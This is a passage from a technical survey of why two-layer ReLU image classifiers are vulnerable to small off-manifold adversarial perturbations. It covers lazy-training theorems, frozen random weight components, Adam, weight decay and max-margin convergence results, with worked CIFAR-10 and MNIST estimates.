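Finally, the gradient changes by only a small fraction of √D over any step of length order 1/√D. This is the hardest part to prove, and both limits on the width come from it. Wang and colleagues bound the change for one perturbation at a time, then cover all possible perturbations with a fine grid and show that the bound holds at every grid point. The grid needs exponentially many points in D, so the probability of failure at each point has to be extremely small.

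To combine the lemmas, suppose that N(x) is positive and take the step z = −η∇N(x). If Δ is the largest change in the gradient along the way, then

N(x + z) ≤ N(x) − η‖∇N(x)‖² + η‖∇N(x)‖·Δ.

When Δ is at most half the gradient's length, the right-hand side is negative once η exceeds 2N(x)/‖∇N(x)‖². At that point the step is just over 2N(x)/‖∇N(x)‖ long, which is a constant divided by √D.

A corollary extends this result to any distribution of unit-length inputs. On average over the starting weights, the attack fails on at most a fraction γ of the inputs, so the probability that it fails on more than a tenth of them is at most 10γ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − 10γ, every network in the lazy ball misclassifies at least 90% of inputs under perturbations of order 1/√D, up to logarithmic factors. A network can thus classify nearly all clean inputs correctly and still have a robust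 accuracy of at most 10%.

The theorem also applies to some networks outside the ball. Multiplying all first-layer weights by the same positive number never changes the sign of the output, so a network whose weights have grown a great deal is still covered if shrinking them by a common factor would bring it back into the ball. This requires the weights to keep almost the same directions and relative lengths.

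### The width that the theorem needs

If the unspecified constants are set to 1, no network of realistic size satisfies both limits on the width. For CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072, the width would have to be at least D^2.4, or about 230 million, and at most exp(D^0.24), or about 960. For MNIST the two limits are 8.8 million and 140. The limits first become compatible near D = 3 million, the number of values in a colour photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, and the width would then have to be about 3 × 10¹⁵.

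Other constants would change these figures, but the upper limit looks more like a product of the proof than a property of networks. Bubeck and colleagues note that a small change to their argument raises the exponent from 0.24 to any value below 1/2. If the change carries over from random to lazy networks, an exponent of 0.37 would be enough for some widths to satisfy both limits at D = 3,072, though only widths above 230 million. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit for random networks. The lower limit of D^2.4 is also far above the roughly D·log²D neurons that suffice for a random network. Until someone closes these gaps, only experiments can support the claim that the theorem describes ordinary networks.

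### Experiments on two digits

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to separate MNIST 0s from 1s, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They shrank the images to vary D from 25 to 784 and used widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They stopped training as soon as any weight vector left the lazy ball, using values of C between 10 and 40. Every network still misclassified fewer than 1% of the test images.

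They then looked for the shortest step along the gradient that flipped each prediction. The step's length relative to the input fell roughly as 1/√D, while the gradient's length grew roughly as √D, in line with the theorem. Widening the ball made the perturbations longer, which also fits the theory, because a larger C lets training push the scores further from zero. All of these networks lie far outside the window of widths, so the agreement suggests that the behaviour extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

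A second set of experiments used adversarial training, which might have found robust networks inside the ball. After every update, Wang and colleagues moved the weights back into the ball if they had left it. They attacked the networks with many small gradient steps instead of one. At a width of 1,000 and C = 10, robust accuracy collapsed when the perturbation reached a length of about 5/√D, which is 0.18 for full-size digits of length 1. The networks resisted smaller perturbations, and slightly larger ones reduced robust accuracy to 0%. If the gradient keeps its initial length of √(D/2), a sign change at 5/√D corresponds to a score of about 3.5, which a ball with C = 10 allows.

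They fixed the perturbation at 0.2 and varied the width m and the radius of the ball. Robust accuracy stayed near zero for small radii and jumped once weights could move further than about 25/√m. Beyond that radius, adversarial training produced networks that withstood the attack completely. At a width of 1,000, the radius is 0.79, or 3% of a weight vector's starting length.

Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness may therefore require leaving the lazy regime, but the result does not quite show this. A ball of radius 25/√m is still within the lazy regime, with C = 25 instead of C = 10, because its radius shrinks to zero as the network widens. The theorem applies to any constant C, but the adversarial perturbation it guarantees gets larger as C grows, so it does not rule out networks with C = 25 that resist a perturbation of 0.2. A more informative experiment would keep C at 25 and increase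 D to see whether the perturbation that such networks can withstand still falls as 1/√D.

### How much of the gradient points off the manifold

The theorem assumes no data manifold, but it is connected to low-dimensional data through the direction of the gradient. Montanari and Wu derive an exact formula for a random two-layer network: the gradient at x is a small multiple of x plus a random vector that favours no direction orthogonal to x. If the data lie in a subspace of dimension d, all g off-manifold directions are orthogonal to x. On average, they therefore account for g/(D − 1), or about g/D, of the gradient's squared length. For CIFAR-10, where Melamed and colleagues count 216 principal components, this share is 93%.

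Restricting an attacker to off-manifold directions therefore makes the attack only slightly harder. To first order, an off-manifold step has to be longer than an unconstrained one by a factor of √(D/g), which is 1.04 in this example, while a step along the manifold has to be longer by √(D/d), or 3.8. In absolute terms, the off-manifold distance is of order 1/√g and the on-manifold distance is of order 1/√d, so when d is small, the random part of the gradient adds little vulnerability along the manifold.

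For the three image classifiers of Shamir and colleagues, adversarial perturbations were longer when confined to the manifold, by a ratio within a factor of two of √(D/d). The lazy-training account therefore predicts roughly the right ratio without assuming dimples, although those experiments don't show that the classifiers trained lazily.

Training lowers the off-manifold share somewhat. When the data lie exactly in a subspace, gradient descent changes only the part of each weight vector inside it, so these changes affect the gradient only within that subspace. For D = 784 and C = 10, about half of the neurons are active, and the changes in their weights can add a vector of length at most 5 to a gradient of length 20. With d = 153, this could reduce the off-manifold share from 80% to about 63% at worst, ignoring the few neurons that switch on or off. The reduction shrinks toward zero as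 D grows with C fixed.

The theorem also holds for data that fill the whole sphere, where a perturbation can move a unit-length input off the manifold only by changing its length. But on such data the theorem is weak evidence against lazy training, because any balanced classifier has a boundary close to most inputs. A robust classifier can exist when the data are low-dimensional, and the fragility is the network's fault only when one does. The theorem's step has both on-manifold and off-manifold parts, so it makes a purely off-manifold attack plausible but doesn't prove that one exists.

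### Whether lazy networks have to be fragile

Some results on adversarial training seem to contradict Wang and colleagues. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019), Gao and colleagues conclude that adversarial training finds robust networks in the same regime. Wang and colleagues reply that Gao and colleagues assume a robust network exists near the starting weights, which their own theorem gives reason to doubt. They add that the 2019 result bounds the robust error only on the training set, while their theorem concerns new inputs.

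The last point does not help much, because the theorem also applies to training examples if the training set is taken as the input distribution in the corollary. Also, not every such result assumes its conclusion. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proves that adversarial training reaches a low robust loss on the training set in ReLU networks of polynomial width. A key step shows that networks near their starting weights can approximate a step function, which jumps from one value to another and is flat elsewhere.

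The conflict largely disappears if "near" can mean different distances. Wang and colleagues hold C fixed while D grows. To withstand perturbations of length r, a network whose gradient has length √(D/2) needs a score of at least about r·√(D/2). Shifts of C/√m can raise the score by at most about C/2, so C must be at least about r·√(2D). For r = 0.2 and D = 784, this gives C ≈ 8. The experiments needed about 25, which is unsurprising because the same shifts have to work for every digit at once.

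For a fixed r, the required C therefore grows as √D. But the weights still move by only C/√m, which can be made arbitrarily small by widening the network. A network can therefore be robust even if its training is lazy in the sense of Chizat and colleagues, who require only that the network stay close to its linear approximation. Wang and colleagues rule out robustness only in networks whose scores stay bounded as D grows.

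Results on average robustness conflict even less with the theorem. Zhu and colleagues found in 2022 that greater width can improve robustness averaged over perturbations, as opposed to robustness to the worst one. A perturbation of length r in a random direction changes the output of a random network by only about 0.7r, because the gradient's length is spread over D directions. To flip the sign of a typical output, such a perturbation would have to be about as long as the input, so a network can be robust to random noise and still be fragile to an attacker who knows its gradient.

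The scale of the starting weights also matters. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), who compared two-layer networks in several learning regimes, attribute part of the fragility of lazy networks to badly scaled random weights. By the estimates above, if all first-layer weights start ten times smaller, the random gradient is ten times shorter, and a network trained to the same scores can withstand off-manifold perturbations about ten times as long. Chizat and colleagues made training lazier by starting from larger random weights, which by this reasoning also makes the network more fragile.

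A different initialization can remove the random gradient. Suppose neurons start in pairs with the same weight vector and opposite output weights. The two neurons in each pair cancel at every input, so the network's output and its input gradient start at zero. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the signs of the output weights are independent. If the data lie exactly in a subspace, training changes the weight vectors only within that subspace, so their off-manifold components still cancel wherever both neurons are active. The share of pairs with only one active neuron is of order C/√m, so with C and D fixed, the off-manifold gradient tends to zero as the network widens. Such a wide network trains lazily but has almost no off-manifold gradient, so the fragility must come from the random weights that lazy training leaves in place, not from lazy training itself.

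## Weights orthogonal to the data are never trained

Random starting weights can also persist when training is not lazy. When the data lie exactly in a subspace, gradient descent never changes the part of a weight vector orthogonal to that subspace, however much the rest changes. Melamed and colleagues prove that these unchanged random parts make a trained two-layer ReLU network's output change steeply in directions orthogonal to the subspace. For narrow networks, they also prove that an off-manifold perturbation changes the predicted class.

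### Why gradient descent leaves part of each weight vector alone

Take a single linear unit with output w·x. The derivative of its logistic loss on an example (x, y) with respect to w is

−y·x / (1 + e^(y·w·x)).

The gradient of the loss on a training example x with respect to a first-layer neuron's weight vector w is a scalar multiple of x, so a gradient step on that example moves w along x. Any series of steps therefore adds a weighted sum of training examples to the starting value of w. If all the examples lie in the data subspace, so does their weighted sum, and the part of w orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

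For example, suppose all the data lie on the line through the origin and (3, 1). Every step then changes w by a multiple of (3, 1), so w₁ − 3w₂, which measures w along the orthogonal direction (1, −3), stays the same throughout training.

The same holds for each neuron of a two-layer ReLU network. The derivative of the loss with respect to neuron i's weights wᵢ is a multiple of x if the neuron is active at x and zero otherwise. Gradient steps therefore never change the part of wᵢ orthogonal to the data subspace, its frozen component fᵢ.

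The argument does not require lazy training. The on-manifold part of wᵢ can change by any amount and in any direction, and neurons can switch on and off at many data points. The argument holds for any network width, step size and number of steps. It also covers training on random batches of examples and training with momentum, which adds up past gradients.

The frozen components also have no influence on training, because fᵢ·x is zero for every x in the data subspace. Two networks that differ only in their initial frozen components train identically and give the same output on all the data. After training, the frozen components are therefore still independent normal variables, unrelated to which neurons are active at a given data point. This lets Melamed and colleagues apply the mathematics of random networks to a trained one.

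Earlier work had found the same effect in simpler models. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) describes a "frozen subspace" where gradient descent does not change the weights, and concludes that large networks generalise well only if they start with small weights. *Minnorm training* (2018) likewise attributes poor generalisation to starting weights that persist in this subspace. In those models, the frozen weights add errors on ordinary test inputs, which can lie partly outside the span of the training examples. Melamed and colleagues study a setting where training and test inputs lie in the same subspace, so the frozen components have no effect unless an input is moved off that subspace.

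### Biases, shifted data and Adam

Many networks add a trainable constant, called a bias, to each neuron's input. Biases do not affect the argument, because the derivative with respect to wᵢ is still a multiple of x.

Shifting the data away from the origin reduces the number of frozen directions by one. Suppose the data lie in a flat sheet, and let c be the point of the sheet nearest the origin. Every example is then c plus a vector along the sheet, so training can change the weights along c as well. The other g − 1 off-manifold directions stay frozen, which leaves none if g is 1. In the CIFAR-10 example with 216 principal components, the number would fall from 2,856 to 2,855.

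The argument can fail for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size, so that weights with small gradients move faster. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, note that without its memory of past gradients, Adam reduces to sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. For data on the line through (3, 1), the gradient is always a multiple of (3, 1), but a sign step is a multiple of (1, 1), so w moves half a unit perpendicular to the line for every unit it moves along it.

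There is an exception when the data subspace lines up with the coordinate axes, for instance because certain pixels are black in every image. The gradient for those pixels' weights is exactly zero, and it stays zero when Adam rescales it. The proof by Melamed and colleagues rotates any data subspace into this position. This step is valid for gradient descent because rotating the data and the weights together leaves the training run unchanged. Adam rescales each coordinate's gradient separately, so a rotation changes the trained weights.

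Adam seems to make the fragility worse. Ma and colleagues analysed a linear model whose data have no variance along certain wave patterns. Gradient descent leaves the weights on these patterns at their starting values, while sign gradient descent can make them larger. They also trained networks on seven datasets with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp, a close relative of Adam. The networks had similar accuracy on ordinary test inputs, but those trained with stochastic gradient descent were much more robust to random noise and adversarial perturbations. Noise made of the broadest patterns lowered accuracy about equally for all the networks, but noise made of finer patterns lowered it more for those trained with Adam and RMSProp.

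Images still vary slightly along the fine patterns, so these patterns are only approximately off-manifold and their weights are never exactly frozen. The networks were also mostly convolutional, and the optimisers could have made them differ in other ways. The comparison therefore suggests that leaving off-manifold weights at their random values is better than letting Adam move them, but it does not isolate this effect.

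### How steep the output is off the data

At a data point x, the off-manifold part of the input gradient is the sum of uᵢfᵢ over the k active neurons. In Melamed and colleagues' scaling, an image has length about √D and each fᵢ has g random coordinates of variance 1/D. Multiplying by uᵢ = ±1/√m reduces the variance to 1/(mD). The sum of k such independent vectors has variance k/(mD) in each of g directions, so its squared length is close to kg/(mD).

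A standard bound for sums of squared normal variables turns this estimate into a theorem:

√(kg/(2mD)) ≤ length of the off-manifold gradient ≤ √(2kg/(mD)).

Each inequality holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−g/16) over the starting weights. The two bounds differ only by a factor of 2, so they determine the size of the gradient to within that factor.

For CIFAR-10 with g = 2,856 and half the neurons active, the limits are 0.48 and 0.96. The chance that the length falls outside these limits is less than 10⁻⁷⁶. The most likely length is about 0.68, and with so many random coordinates, the length would almost always be within 5% of that.

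Training affects this figure only through the share of active neurons. If training left 1% of them active at x, the off-manifold gradient would shrink to about 0.1. The number, arrangement and labels of the training examples do not otherwise matter. The bounds hold after any number of training steps, although Haldar and colleagues argue that the frozen components lose their importance as training converges.

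Melamed and colleagues keep the output weights uᵢ fixed to simplify the analysis. If training also changes the output weights, the weight components orthogonal to the data still keep their starting values, and the same calculation gives a squared gradient length of about g/D times the sum of uᵢ² over the active neurons. The network therefore becomes steeper in directions orthogonal to the data if the output weights grow during training.

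Starting the neurons in cancelling pairs removes the off-manifold gradient from a wide lazy network, but it gives much weaker protection when training is not lazy. Gradient descent pushes the paired neurons in opposite directions, so at some data points only one of them will be active, and its frozen component will not be cancelled. By the estimate above, if this happens in 10% of the pairs, the off-manifold gradient in the CIFAR-10 example is already about 0.22.

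We need the size of the score to turn the gradient into a distance. Because the logistic loss flattens as correct scores grow, Melamed and colleagues conclude that training effectively stops once the smallest correct score on the training set reaches about (log D)². This grows much more slowly than √D, so in very high dimensions the perturbation is small compared with the input.

At D = 3,072, however, (log D)² is about 64, while an image's length is only about 55. The estimate is a worst case, and training should slow almost to a stop well before scores reach it. For an example with a correct score of 10, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is below 0.00005 in size. Dividing 10 by a gradient of 0.68 gives a distance of about 15, or 27% of the image's length. A score of 1 gives about 1.5, or 3%. The (log D)² estimate applies only to the examples with the smallest correct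 scores, and other inputs can have larger ones.

### One direction that changes every prediction

To prove that a sign change exists even if neurons switch along the way, Melamed and colleagues construct a specific off-manifold perturbation. If the network assigns x to class +1, the perturbation is

z = −α · (sign(u₁)·f₁ + … + sign(uₘ)·fₘ),

where α is a positive number that sets its length. For an x in class −1, the perturbation points the opposite way.

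Adding z to x changes the input of neuron i by fᵢ·z, which has two parts. The first comes from the neuron's own frozen component and equals −sign(uᵢ)·α‖fᵢ‖², about αg/D in size. It lowers the input of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises that of every neuron with a negative one, and both effects lower the score. The second part comes from the frozen components of the other m − 1 neurons and has a random sign and a typical size of α√(gm)/D.

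If g is sufficiently large compared with m, the neuron's own part outweighs the random part for all neurons at once. Activity can then only fall in neurons with positive output weights and only rise in those with negative ones, so no neuron's change raises the score. The proof counts only the k′ neurons that are already active at x and whose output weight has the opposite sign to the prediction. The input of each rises by at least αg/(4D), which lowers the score by at least αg/(4D√m) each. Setting α = 8D√m·|N(x)|/(g·k′) makes the total reduction at least 2|N(x)|, so the score changes sign.

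The resulting perturbation is no longer than

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(D/g).

The theorem requires g ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²D) and holds with probability at least 1 − 5(m·e^(−g/16) + 1/√D). It gives no bound at a point where k′ is zero.

The proof uses z, which includes all the neurons and so pushes both the active and inactive ones the right way. Following the gradient would not work in this proof because the gradient contains only the frozen components of the active neurons. A step along it pushes the inactive neurons in random directions, and some with positive output weights could become active and raise the score again.

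As in random networks, this also makes the perturbation universal, meaning that the same direction works for every data point in a given predicted class. Only the required length depends on x, and a longer step also works because every effect in the proof grows with α. One perturbation can therefore fool the network on all inputs of one predicted class up to a given score, provided enough opposing neurons are active at each input. Because neither fᵢ nor uᵢ changes during training, an attacker who knew the data subspace and the starting weights could work out the direction before training, without seeing any labels.

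The guaranteed length is far from tight. In the CIFAR-10 example, if a quarter of all neurons are active and oppose the prediction, the bound is 47|N(x)|, which is less than the length of the image only when |N(x)| is below about 1.2. If the network were linear around x, a step of about 2.1|N(x)| in the universal direction would be enough, or 1.5|N(x)| along the off-manifold gradient. Most of the difference comes from the conservative constants in the proof and the neurons it leaves out.

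### The theorem covers only narrow networks

The condition on g is very restrictive. For CIFAR-10, where g = 2,856 and D = 3,072, a network with 8 neurons requires g to be at least 2,730, and one with 9 neurons requires at least 3,181. The theorem therefore covers networks with at most 8 neurons, with a probability of at least 91%. For MNIST, where g = 631, the limit is 3 neurons. For ImageNet, which has 150,528 dimensions, it is about 200.

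Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, which is plausible. The proof needs every neuron to respond in the attacker's favour, but an attack needs only the total effect to be in its favour. With 10,000 neurons and the same CIFAR-10 dimensions, the random part of each neuron's response is typically almost twice as large as its own part, so about 30% of the neurons respond the wrong way. The random parts largely cancel in the sum, while the neurons' own parts all lower the score. The attack would therefore probably still succeed, although the proof doesn't cover this case.

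The lower bound on the gradient has no such restriction and holds at any width. For wide networks, what is missing is a proof that the gradient stays large as the input moves off the data. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, provide one for a different kind of neuron. They replace the ReLU with a smooth function whose slope is at least some positive number b everywhere, such as a smoothed version of the leaky ReLU, which passes on a fraction of each negative input instead of replacing it with zero. Let L be the fastest rate at which this slope can change. With probability at least 1 − δ, an off-manifold step of length up to R changes the off-manifold gradient by at most

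20·L·R·(√(log(m/δ)/g) + log(1/δ)/m).

When g is close to D, the off-manifold component of the gradient has length at least about b. If m is at least of order g, the gradient stays nearly constant over steps much shorter than √g. The network is then almost linear off the data, so a step of length roughly |N(x)| divided by the gradient's length should change the prediction.

The constants are again too large for ordinary image sizes. With L = 1, m = 10,000, g = 2,856 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.4R. If b is 0.5, this guarantees that the gradient changes by less than half its length only for steps shorter than about 0.18. But changing the sign of a score of 1 takes a step of at least about 1, because the gradient of such a network has length at most about 1.

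Extending the result to ReLUs is difficult because the on-manifold weights can end up almost anywhere. Training could leave many neurons barely active at some data point, and a tiny step off the manifold would then turn many of them off at once. It could also leave so few neurons active that the gradient is close to zero. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir suggest that stronger assumptions, such as normally distributed data or a network so wide that training barely changes its weights, would exclude these cases.

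The available theorems for ReLU networks therefore leave a large gap at ordinary widths, where only the bounds on the gradient apply. Melamed and colleagues prove that off-manifold perturbations exist in networks with a few neurons. The lazy-training theorem of Wang and colleagues applies only to extremely wide networks, and its perturbations are not purely off-manifold.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

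One remedy is to start with smaller weights. If each starting weight has standard deviation s, usually 1/√D, the upper bound on the off-manifold gradient is s·√(2kg/m). Melamed and colleagues suggest s = 1/(D√2), which brings the bound below 1/√D for any k and g. To first order, an input with a score of order 1 can then withstand off-manifold perturbations of order √D, comparable to the input's own length. For CIFAR-10, these starting weights are about 78 times smaller than usual.

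This bound applies to the gradient at x, but neurons might switch on or off as the input moves away from the data. A cruder estimate allows for this. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so an off-manifold step of length r changes the score by at most r times the largest factor by which the matrix of frozen components can stretch a vector. For a random matrix, that factor is about s(√m + √g). With 10,000 neurons and s = 1/(D√2), an image with a score of 1 is safe from every off-manifold perturbation shorter than about 28, which is half the image's length. Under the standard initialization, the same estimate guarantees safety only for perturbations shorter than 0.36.

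Weight decay shrinks the frozen components during training. With step size η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ before applying the loss gradient update. The loss has no gradient in the frozen directions, so nothing counteracts the shrinking. After T steps, each frozen component is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value, and the upper bound on the off-manifold gradient shrinks by the same factor. In the directions where the data vary, gradient updates can restore the weight components needed to fit the training examples.

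For the gradient to fall below 1/√D, the factor (1 − ηλ)^T has to shrink to 1/√(2D), about 1/78 for CIFAR-10. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, each step shrinks the frozen components by 0.005%, so this takes about 87,000 steps. With batches of 128 images, that is about 223 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The frozen components halve about every 14,000 steps, or 35 passes, so a short training run leaves most of the random gradient in place.

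The shrinking also slows when the step size falls, as it does in many training schedules. If the step size drops from 0.1 to 0.01 after 40,000 steps, the frozen components will have shrunk to about 14% of their starting size by then, and shrinking the rest of the way will take another 470,000 steps. So although weight decay can remove this fragility in theory, some of it may remain in a network trained on an ordinary schedule.

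When the data subspace is known exactly, a more direct remedy is to set the frozen components to zero. This has the same effect as projecting every input onto the subspace before classifying it, so outputs on the data stay the same and off-manifold perturbations have no effect. *Minnorm training* uses a network pruned in this way as a benchmark. Its proposed method, which looks for the smallest weights that fit the training examples, eventually reached the benchmark's test performance without manual pruning. Real images lie only near a subspace, so zeroing these components would also discard some information.

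### Experiments on flat data

Melamed and colleagues first plotted decision boundaries in two dimensions. They placed seven points along a diagonal line through the origin and trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons until every point had a correct score of at least 0.3. Under the default initialization, the boundary ran close to the line of data, so a small step off the line crossed it. The boundary was much farther away when they divided the starting weights by 3 or used weight decay. A five-layer network produced similar plots.

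Another experiment used 25 points on a grid in a horizontal plane through the origin of three-dimensional space. Smaller initial weights and weight decay each made the decision boundary almost perpendicular to the plane, so it cut between the classes instead of running alongside them.

These plots illustrate the mechanism but barely test the theorems. Each has a single off-manifold direction, and at g = 1 the lower bound on the gradient is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only 6%. Melamed and colleagues also plotted the grid at a height of 0.5 instead of 0, using a different initialization that made the effect of the remedies milder and easier to see. In that version, training does change the vertical weights, because every training example has a vertical coordinate of 0.5. Each gradient step moves a neuron's vertical weight by half as much as its bias.

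A larger experiment used two datasets with hundreds of off-manifold directions. One was a set of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space. The other was MNIST projected onto its 32 leading principal components, which leaves 752 directions orthogonal to the data. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on each dataset, dividing the first layer's starting weights by a range of factors. They then attacked 200 randomly chosen points with many small gradient steps and recorded the size of the perturbation that changed each prediction. They ran the attack restricted to the data subspace, restricted to the directions orthogonal to it, and unrestricted.

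On both datasets, smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to the off-manifold and unrestricted attacks but had almost no effect on robustness to the attack within the data subspace. Frozen weight components would produce this pattern, since they don't affect the output within that subspace. If smaller starting weights had simply led to larger scores, robustness within the subspace would have improved as well.

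An unrestricted attacker can stay within the subspace, so smaller starting weights can't make the shortest successful perturbation longer than the shortest one on the manifold. Suppose a network is nearly linear around an input, and changing its prediction takes a step of length 1 off the manifold or 5 along it. The shortest unrestricted step then has length of about 0.98. Making the off-manifold gradient ten times smaller raises the off-manifold distance to 10, but the unrestricted distance only to about 4.5.

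Projecting MNIST onto 32 components also makes the theory's main assumption true by construction. Training on the original digits would gradually change most of the weights frozen in this experiment. The results confirm that frozen components make networks more vulnerable to adversarial attack when the data is exactly flat, even in networks with one more layer than the theorems cover. They do not show how much of an ordinary MNIST classifier's vulnerability has the same cause.

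## The convergence account: fully trained networks rely on off-manifold offsets

If training continued forever, the frozen components would eventually stop mattering, because they would keep their starting size while the rest of each weight vector grew without limit. Haldar and colleagues argue that networks would still be vulnerable off the manifold even then. In their model, different clusters of examples sit at slightly different off-manifold positions. A fully trained network uses these positions to tell the classes apart, and an attacker can exploit this by changing an example's off-manifold position.

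### What long training converges to

The argument starts from a theorem by Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a factor multiplies every output by a fixed power of that factor. Doubling both layers of a two-layer ReLU network quadruples its outputs and changes no prediction, so only the direction of the full weight vector θ matters. The normalised margin is the smallest correct score on the training set divided by ‖θ‖². Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin keeps rising, and that it converges to its value at a stationary point of the max-margin problem:

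minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yⱼN(xⱼ) ≥ 1 for every training example j.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends this kind of result to some deep networks that are not exactly homogeneous.

At a stationary point, no small change can shorten θ, to first order, without lowering the score of some example whose correct score is exactly 1. This is only possible if θ is a combination of the directions that raise those scores:

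θ = λ₁y₁∇N(x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇N(xₙ).

The gradients here are with respect to the weights. Each λⱼ is zero or positive, and it is zero for every example with a correct score above 1. The derivative of N(xⱼ) with respect to neuron i's weights is uᵢxⱼ if the neuron is active on example j and zero otherwise. Writing aᵢⱼ for 1 in the first case and 0 in the second,

wᵢ = uᵢ · (λ₁y₁aᵢ₁x₁ + … + λₙyₙaᵢₙxₙ).

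Each weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, with no term left over from its random starting value. If a neuron has a positive output weight, its weight vector points towards the class +1 examples that activate the neuron and away from the class −1 examples that activate it.

For data on the line through (3, 1), every weight vector becomes a multiple of (3, 1), apart from the frozen remainder. Haldar and colleagues therefore attribute the vulnerability found by Melamed and colleagues to training for a finite time from large starting weights. The remainder may take extremely long to become negligible, because the logistic loss has almost no gradient on examples with large scores. In 2026, Haldar and co-authors proposed a further account based on slow learning.

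Lyu and Li suggest that longer training might make networks more robust, since the margin is closely related to robustness. For a linear classifier, the normalised margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. In a two-layer network, however, the margin is relative to the length of the weights in both layers, and a network with a large margin can still have a boundary close to the data.

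### Non-robust solutions for well-separated data

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied training inputs of length √D that are nearly orthogonal to one another. They proved that if the two classes are of similar size, then at every stationary point of the max-margin problem, a perturbation of order √(D/n) changes the prediction for all n training examples. The perturbation is a multiple of y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ, subtracted from examples of class +1 and added to those of class −1. It depends only on the training set and works for every network width.

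A small example shows where the √(D/n) comes from. Let D = 784 and take n = 100 orthogonal inputs, 50 per class, each of length 28. Two neurons can classify them. One has a weight vector equal to the sum of the class +1 inputs divided by D, and the other does the same for class −1. Every training example is then classified correctly with a score of 1. An attacker can combine all 100 input directions in one perturbation, and a step of length √(D/n) = 2.8 brings the score to zero.

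Vardi and colleagues also construct a more robust network for such data, with one neuron per example. Neuron j has weight vector 2xⱼ/D and a bias of −1. Its input is +1 on its own example and −1 on every other, so exactly one neuron is active for each example. A perturbation of length √D/4, or 7, changes each neuron's input by at most 1/2, so no neuron switches on or off and the prediction stays the same.

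The max-margin problem favours the fragile network because it has much smaller weights. If the two layers are rescaled to equal length, ½‖θ‖² is about 0.5 for the two-neuron network and 100 for the robust one. Most of the difference comes from the biases that keep each neuron in the robust network inactive on other examples.

The theorem covers only the training examples, and it allows at most about D/3 of them when the inputs are exactly orthogonal. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation also changed almost all labels when the training set had many more than D examples.

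Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both limits in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* by assuming that the data form K clusters. The cluster centres have length √D and are nearly orthogonal, but each cluster can contain many similar examples. With at least K·(ln D)² training examples, every stationary point classifies nearly all new examples correctly. But if each class has a sizeable fraction of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(D/K) changes nearly all of these predictions. A network with one neuron per cluster is also accurate and withstands any perturbation shorter than √D/8.

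The perturbation is small compared with the input only if K is large, and the theorem limits K. For D = 3,072, exactly orthogonal centres and tight clusters (a standard deviation of 1/√D in each coordinate), it allows at most 9 clusters. With 9 clusters, the same linear estimate gives a perturbation a third of the input's length. For the perturbation to be a vanishing fraction of the input, as the theorem describes, D must be much larger.

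Both results show that long training can produce a fragile network when a robust one exists, but neither concerns perturbations that leave the manifold. The perturbation in the clustered case is a signed sum of cluster centres, so it moves the input slightly closer to the other class. With 10 orthogonal clusters, the distance to each centre of the other class falls from 1.41√D to 1.30√D. The perturbed input is only 0.32√D from its own centre, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would still classify it correctly.

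### How offsets between clusters enter the weights

Haldar and colleagues adapt the clustered model to low-dimensional data. An example from cluster r is the sum of

- a point in a d-dimensional subspace, close to a cluster centre of length √d;
- an offset, which is the same for every example in the cluster and has D random coordinates with mean 0 and variance τ²;
- noise with a length of at most 1.

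If each cluster came from a different camera, the faint pattern that a camera leaves on all its pictures would be an offset of this kind.

Let oᵣ be the off-manifold part of cluster r's offset, with a length of about τ√g. Every training input in the cluster has the same off-manifold part oᵣ, apart from noise. Inserting this into the formula for the weights gives

off-manifold part of wᵢ ≈ uᵢ · (y₁Λᵢ₁o₁ + … + y_KΛᵢ_Ko_K),

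where Λᵢᵣ is the sum of the λⱼ over the examples in cluster r that activate neuron i. Haldar and colleagues call this part "volatile biases", because on ordinary examples it only adds a constant for each cluster.

The network uses the offsets because they move the clusters further apart, so smaller weights can separate them. Suppose both the centres and the offsets are orthogonal, and let s = τ√g be the length of each offset. A linear classifier that gives every centre a correct score of 1 needs weights of squared length K/d without the offsets, but only K/(d + s²) with them.

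The attack on a class +1 example subtracts a multiple of y₁o₁ + … + y_Ko_K. Like the perturbation that Melamed and colleagues construct, this pushes every neuron in the direction that helps the attacker. In the proof, the first part of the step ensures that every neuron with a negative output weight is at or above its activation threshold. The rest of the step then lowers the network's output by a known amount per unit of length. Since the output on an ordinary example is at most 2, lowering it by 3 makes it −1 or less.

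### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem assumes that training has converged to a stationary point of the max-margin problem. The network then correctly classifies a new example that follows the same model, with the same cluster offsets as in training, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−D/16). With high probability, an off-manifold perturbation and an on-manifold perturbation can each change such an example's predicted class while being no larger than the bounds below, up to constant factors. In these bounds, c is the smaller class's share of the clusters.

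| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | d / (c·τ·√(K·g)) | d·√(2 log 2g) / (c·g·τ) |
| On-manifold | √d / (c·√(K·(2 + τ²))) | (√d + τ·√(2 log 2d)) / (c·(2 + τ²)) |

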